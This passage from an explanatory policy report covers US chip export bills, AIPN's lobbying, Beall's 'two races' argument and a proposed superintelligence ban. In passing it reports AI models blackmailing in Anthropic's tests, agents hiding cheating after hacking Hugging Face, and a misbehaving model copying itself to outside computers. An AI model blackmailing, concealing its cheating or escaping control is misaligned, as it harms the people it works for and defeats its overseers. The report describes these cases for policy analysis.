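| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Passed committee 42–2 in January, with one member voting present; in the package |
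| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Passed committee in April; in the package with softer rules on servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control the renting of chips abroad | Passed the House in January; not in the package as a separate bill, but AI OVERWATCH has language on remote access |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Produce security guidance against theft | Not among the three bills in the package |
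| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority for scarce chips | Removed from the previous year's defence package |

AIPN probably deserves only a little of the credit for this progress. It lobbied on the Chip Security Act, but so did others, and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three bills in the package. Events also changed the politics. Reuters reported in November that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limits on chip exports. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had just stepped down temporarily over reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang later told senators he did not believe it had, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

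### Objections to the controls

Chipmakers have questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that they could do it. Newsroom America noted that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since weakened the objection by announcing on 30 November that overseas companies that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track processors for US government audits. The cost is less certain and would depend on which method Commerce chose. Adding software to existing chips should be cheap to repeat across many units, but inspections abroad need people.

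Foreign buyers might also distrust the hardware, suspecting that a chip that reports its location could report other things or shut down on command. The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) anticipated part of this problem by suggesting that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partners. That might appeal to a country that needs many chips and is now suspected of being a smuggling route. But Washington would have to deliver the easier access, because tracking alone does little for an honest buyer.

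Smugglers would also adapt. They could deceive inspectors, buy through new front companies or rent chips instead of importing them. Chips that left the United States before the rules took effect would also escape many of the checks. Supporters can fairly reply that the controls would still be useful if they made smuggling slower, riskier and more expensive. Enforcement needs staff to follow up the reports, and the White House has requested another $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Rocco in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which passed committee in April, would reward people who report smuggling.

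Lost sales are mainly an argument against AI OVERWATCH, since the Chip Security Act would not ban sales. Faisal reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, though it had told investors to expect nothing from the country. At the 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue surging after earlier export controls, and Clark said AI companies kept buying more computing power than they had planned. This suggests that controls need not cripple Nvidia, though its revenue might have risen even further without them.

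Some opponents say a ban would backfire by pushing China to make better chips itself. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describes their alternative, which is to keep China dependent on American technology by selling it chips that are not the most advanced. Americans for Responsible Innovation countered with a fact sheet citing China's admission that it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips. The MATCH Act would also partly address the opponents' concern by restricting the Dutch and Japanese machines that Chinese chipmakers need. China already has strong reasons to replace American chips, so continued sales might not change its plans much. A ban would have the most effect in its early years and less as Chinese factories improved.

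### Loss of control in an American laboratory

None of these measures would stop an American company from losing control of its own model. American laboratories can buy chips legally and run them at home, where the export rules do not apply. Even abroad, a location check shows only where a chip is, not what it is running. Clark told the committee that companies could manage risks like Anthropic's blackmail result at home but that the United States could not do so in China. Yet that result came from Anthropic's model, and Clark said models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests.

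Security measures against theft, such as strict limits on who can reach a model's weights and alarms on large data transfers, could also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to an outside computer, but they would not stop it from doing damage through systems the company had already connected it to. The chip controls could at most reduce the number of places where a dangerous system might be built, and perhaps give American developers more time to make their own systems safe.

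## How does the group combine warnings about superintelligence with competition against China?

Beall told Congress that the United States is in two races and can win only one of them. In his written statement for the June 2025 hearing, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he described the first as a contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second is a race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation". His argument runs roughly like this:

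1. AI will be a major source of economic and military power, so the United States should stay ahead of China.
2. Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe if any country built it under present conditions, though a hostile country would be worse.
3. Reaching superintelligence first would therefore not be enough to keep Americans safe.
4. America should compete hard over AI in general, while preparing for superintelligence and staying open to a deal with China about it.

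The argument also depends on a premise Beall did not state, that the country can speed up in the first race without speeding up in the second. That is doubtful, because the same companies are in both. They sell general-purpose models to businesses and governments, then spend the income on training more capable ones.

### What Beall wants to promote

Beall wants soldiers and intelligence officers to get new AI tools in days instead of the months or years that approval now takes. He told the House Select Committee on the CCP that AI could help make the US military "twice as lethal at half the cost". He also wants the government to help sell the "American AI stack" (chips, models and related services) abroad.

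Beall said an energy shortfall and slow regulation in the United States could push companies to build data centres abroad. He thought that was probably acceptable in the near term if American firms kept control of the chips, but he also wanted the country to build more at home.

He called for "deregulation and acceleration" without naming a rule to repeal. His examples were military procurement and energy, not the safety of AI models, so the slogan sounds broader than the proposals behind it. Most of these proposals would spread existing AI faster without directly making it more capable. But they would also bring developers more customers and electricity, which would help them build the next generation of models.

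### A treaty or a narrow dialogue

Beall's written statement went further than his speech and raised the idea of a treaty. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and compared it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. In his speech, he dropped that line and proposed only the narrow dialogue, and only if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. He added that he was not suggesting a Facebook friend request. He may have softened the proposal because the committee's purpose is to compete with China, but he did not explain the change.

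The condition could cause trouble because two governments that distrust each other would need a long time to agree on inspections, and they might not have that long once dangerous systems were close. Beall seemed aware of the problem. He told Representative Seth Moulton, a Democrat, that governments always act too early or too late on issues that change exponentially.

In both versions, a deal depended on "appropriate verification measures", which Beall did not describe. Negotiators would first have to agree on what to forbid, perhaps training runs above a certain size or systems that design their own successors. Each country would then need to know where the other kept its large stocks of chips and have some way to check how they were being used. Satellite images can show a big data centre and its power supply, but not whether the work inside is a forbidden training run or ordinary commercial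 activity. Inspectors would need access to records or to the chips themselves, and both sides would worry about exposing military and trade secrets. The deal would also need a response to cheating that was quick enough to be effective.

Chip tracking might help with some of the counting, but only for American chips whose location the government knows. If export controls push China to make more of its own chips, American officials will know less about how much computing power China has. Beall also did not say whether American companies would have to admit Chinese or international inspectors, which Congress would surely ask about.

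Moulton wanted something like a Geneva convention for the extreme uses of AI. Mahnken thought the world was "so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop. Beall said the United States should decide what it wants on three subjects. The first was strategic stability, since AI might invent missiles or missile defences that upset the nuclear balance. The second was autonomous weapons, for which the Pentagon has had its own rules since 2012. The third was superintelligence, but Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what limits he had in mind.

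### Does slowing China make room for care?

Beall responds to worries about speed by saying that what matters is America's pace relative to China's. For example, if American developers were six months ahead of China and careful testing delayed them by four, their lead would shrink to two months. If chip controls slowed China enough to extend the original lead to a year, American developers could do the same testing and still be eight months ahead.

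This shows that America has time for some caution, but not that anyone would use the time that way. American companies also race each other, so a longer lead over China gives none of them a reason to wait while domestic rivals carry on. A rule that bound them all would solve this problem. Beall's reply therefore depends on the federal guardrails he also asked for, and on China being unable to close the gap by copying.

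Representative Dusty Johnson told Clark that he wanted to believe there was no trade-off between safety and speed, but pointed out that resources were scarce. Mahnken feared moving too slowly and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

Clark's denial of a trade-off is less convincing now. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. OpenAI and xAI backed him. But Clark had qualified his claim with "so far". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, the blogger thezvi accepted the claim for the time being but expected "far more real tradeoffs" later.

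Mahnken's suspicion about China also needs updating. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers may take this as the journal's own view. The article did not call for a slowdown, however, and the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds close to Beall's red line. People in China do discuss the danger, but that does not mean Chinese companies will hold back.

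### Objections to the language of a race

Talk of a race can encourage the behaviour that Beall warns about. Beall had just described superintelligence as a danger to everyone when Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, told the same hearing that the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the century. Torres wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

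thezvi liked Beall's distinction between the two races but thought most of the hearing took for granted that beating China was what mattered. He also attacked the logic of speeding up against a "fast follower", Mahnken's term for a country that improves on other people's inventions. If China can copy each American advance, moving faster mostly makes China move faster too, and everyone reaches the dangerous systems sooner. Better security would weaken this objection, and Beall asked for that as well.

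Another objection is that China may not be running the race that Americans describe. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, American leaders who announce a race to superintelligence could persuade China to join it. But Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build more capable models whatever Americans say.

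Talk of a race could also make an agreement harder, because each side may read the other's warnings as a trick to slow it down. After a week of American warnings in September 2026 about AI destroying humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times opinion piece *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The piece says Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart. China might also dismiss Beall's offer, since he paired it with a promise that America would outcompete it.

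None of this proves that language about competing with China has sped up AI development, since companies had plenty of other reasons to hurry. The language is useful to AIPN because members of Congress who care mainly about China may listen to a warning about loss of control from someone who shares their concern. Beall seems to adjust his emphasis to his audience. Starr's appeal to AIPN's donors did not mention China.

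### An appeal to both parties

Starr said that AIPN split its private events with members of Congress about evenly between the parties, and that some members of both parties had been receptive. Ted Lieu, vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, shared Beall's post about his briefing there.

The hearing is better evidence of interest from both parties because its transcript is public. Among the Republicans, Dunn asked about blackmail, Moran asked about AI that does its own research, and Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Among the Democrats, Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Tokuda cited Beall's testimony, then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and whether any country's failure could produce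 an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Transformer found that the hearing focused on beating China, as its title suggested, but that members also discussed safety substantively.

Preemption offers something to both sides. Companies and many Republicans want to avoid fifty sets of state rules, while supporters of regulation want federal safeguards. Beall's ideal was for Congress to preempt state rules and adopt federal safeguards at the same time. He did not say what Congress should do if it could agree only on preemption, which would remove state protections without replacing them. Clark wanted to keep the option of state action until a federal framework existed, and Moulton feared losing what Congress could learn from the states. The moratorium that prompted the exchange was removed from the budget bill soon afterwards.

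Legislative drafts in 2026 came closer to Beall's ideal. The law firm Mintz (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would require transparency and outside audits and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on bipartisan draft language that would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year. That proposal resembles what AIPN has lobbied for, but neither account links the drafting to AIPN.

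AIPN's access is easier to show than its influence. A member who spends three hours at dinner with Beall has heard his case, but may already have agreed with it or may vote the other way. Lieu shared Beall's post and later put forward a bipartisan AI package with the Republican Jay Obernolte, but that doesn't show that the briefing shaped the package. Better evidence would be a sponsor who credited AIPN for a clause, or a bill that copied its wording, but no public example of either is known. The package may have to wait, since PYMNTS (2026) described it as something of a placeholder until the next Congress meets in January.

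### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further than Beall in September 2026. Their legislation would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and halt work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill unveiled on 23 September would require developers to submit plans to a Department of Artificial Intelligence before building a system and get its approval before releasing one (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

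The ban would cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. On the usual definitions, that includes AGI. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents had already tried to hide their cheating when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Depending on its final wording, the ban could cover some existing models.

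Beall and the two sponsors agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that the United States should seek an international agreement. But a pause conflicts with Beall's call for acceleration, and he asked Congress for tests rather than a ban. The sponsors would restrain American companies before any agreement existed, while Beall would keep competing and agree only to a deal that could be verified. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

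AIPN does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the issue seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, said a ban on AI advances would be "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical and economic progress. Thomas Larsen, who helped with AIPN's legislative strategy in 2025, moved closer to the sponsors' side. He co-wrote a July 2026 essay, not on AIPN's behalf, that proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

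### The administration and China in late 2026

President Trump has taken several positions on AI. In its policy framework, the White House told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, which rules out the department that Sanders and Casar want. IAPP then described a "pivot" by Trump on oversight of leading models. At the United Nations in September, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but his message still contradicted Beall's claim that nobody can win the superintelligence race.

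That same week Trump hosted Xi in Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's short account of the meeting added little detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement relates to autonomous weapons, which Beall had raised with Moulton, but it does not limit superintelligence. Trump still opposed wider rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

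The administration is therefore competing and talking at the same time, much as Beall recommended, though nothing public suggests that he influenced the decision. New American limits on AI chips threatened to strain relations, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but the limits had not stopped the meetings. A verified deal on superintelligence would be much harder than combining export controls with limited talks, and neither country has announced inspections. Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

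### Has the bipartisan approach held?

Combining the two messages has worked best on chips and testing, where Republicans and Democrats have cosponsored bills. Concern about superintelligence also crosses party lines outside Congress. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described a coalition that included Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter.

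The ban could break this pattern. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that both lead sponsors come from the left and that progressives want Democratic presidential candidates to take up the ban. If Republicans came to associate superintelligence with Sanders, Beall would find it harder to raise with them. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticised an earlier Sanders bill, a moratorium on data centres, for mixing safety with electricity prices and the distribution of wealth. Starr warned donors in 2025 that "rapid partisan polarization" could make AIPN's strategy fail. AIPN's silence on the ban may help it keep allies in both parties, but lawmakers have no public answer on whether it would ever support stopping development.
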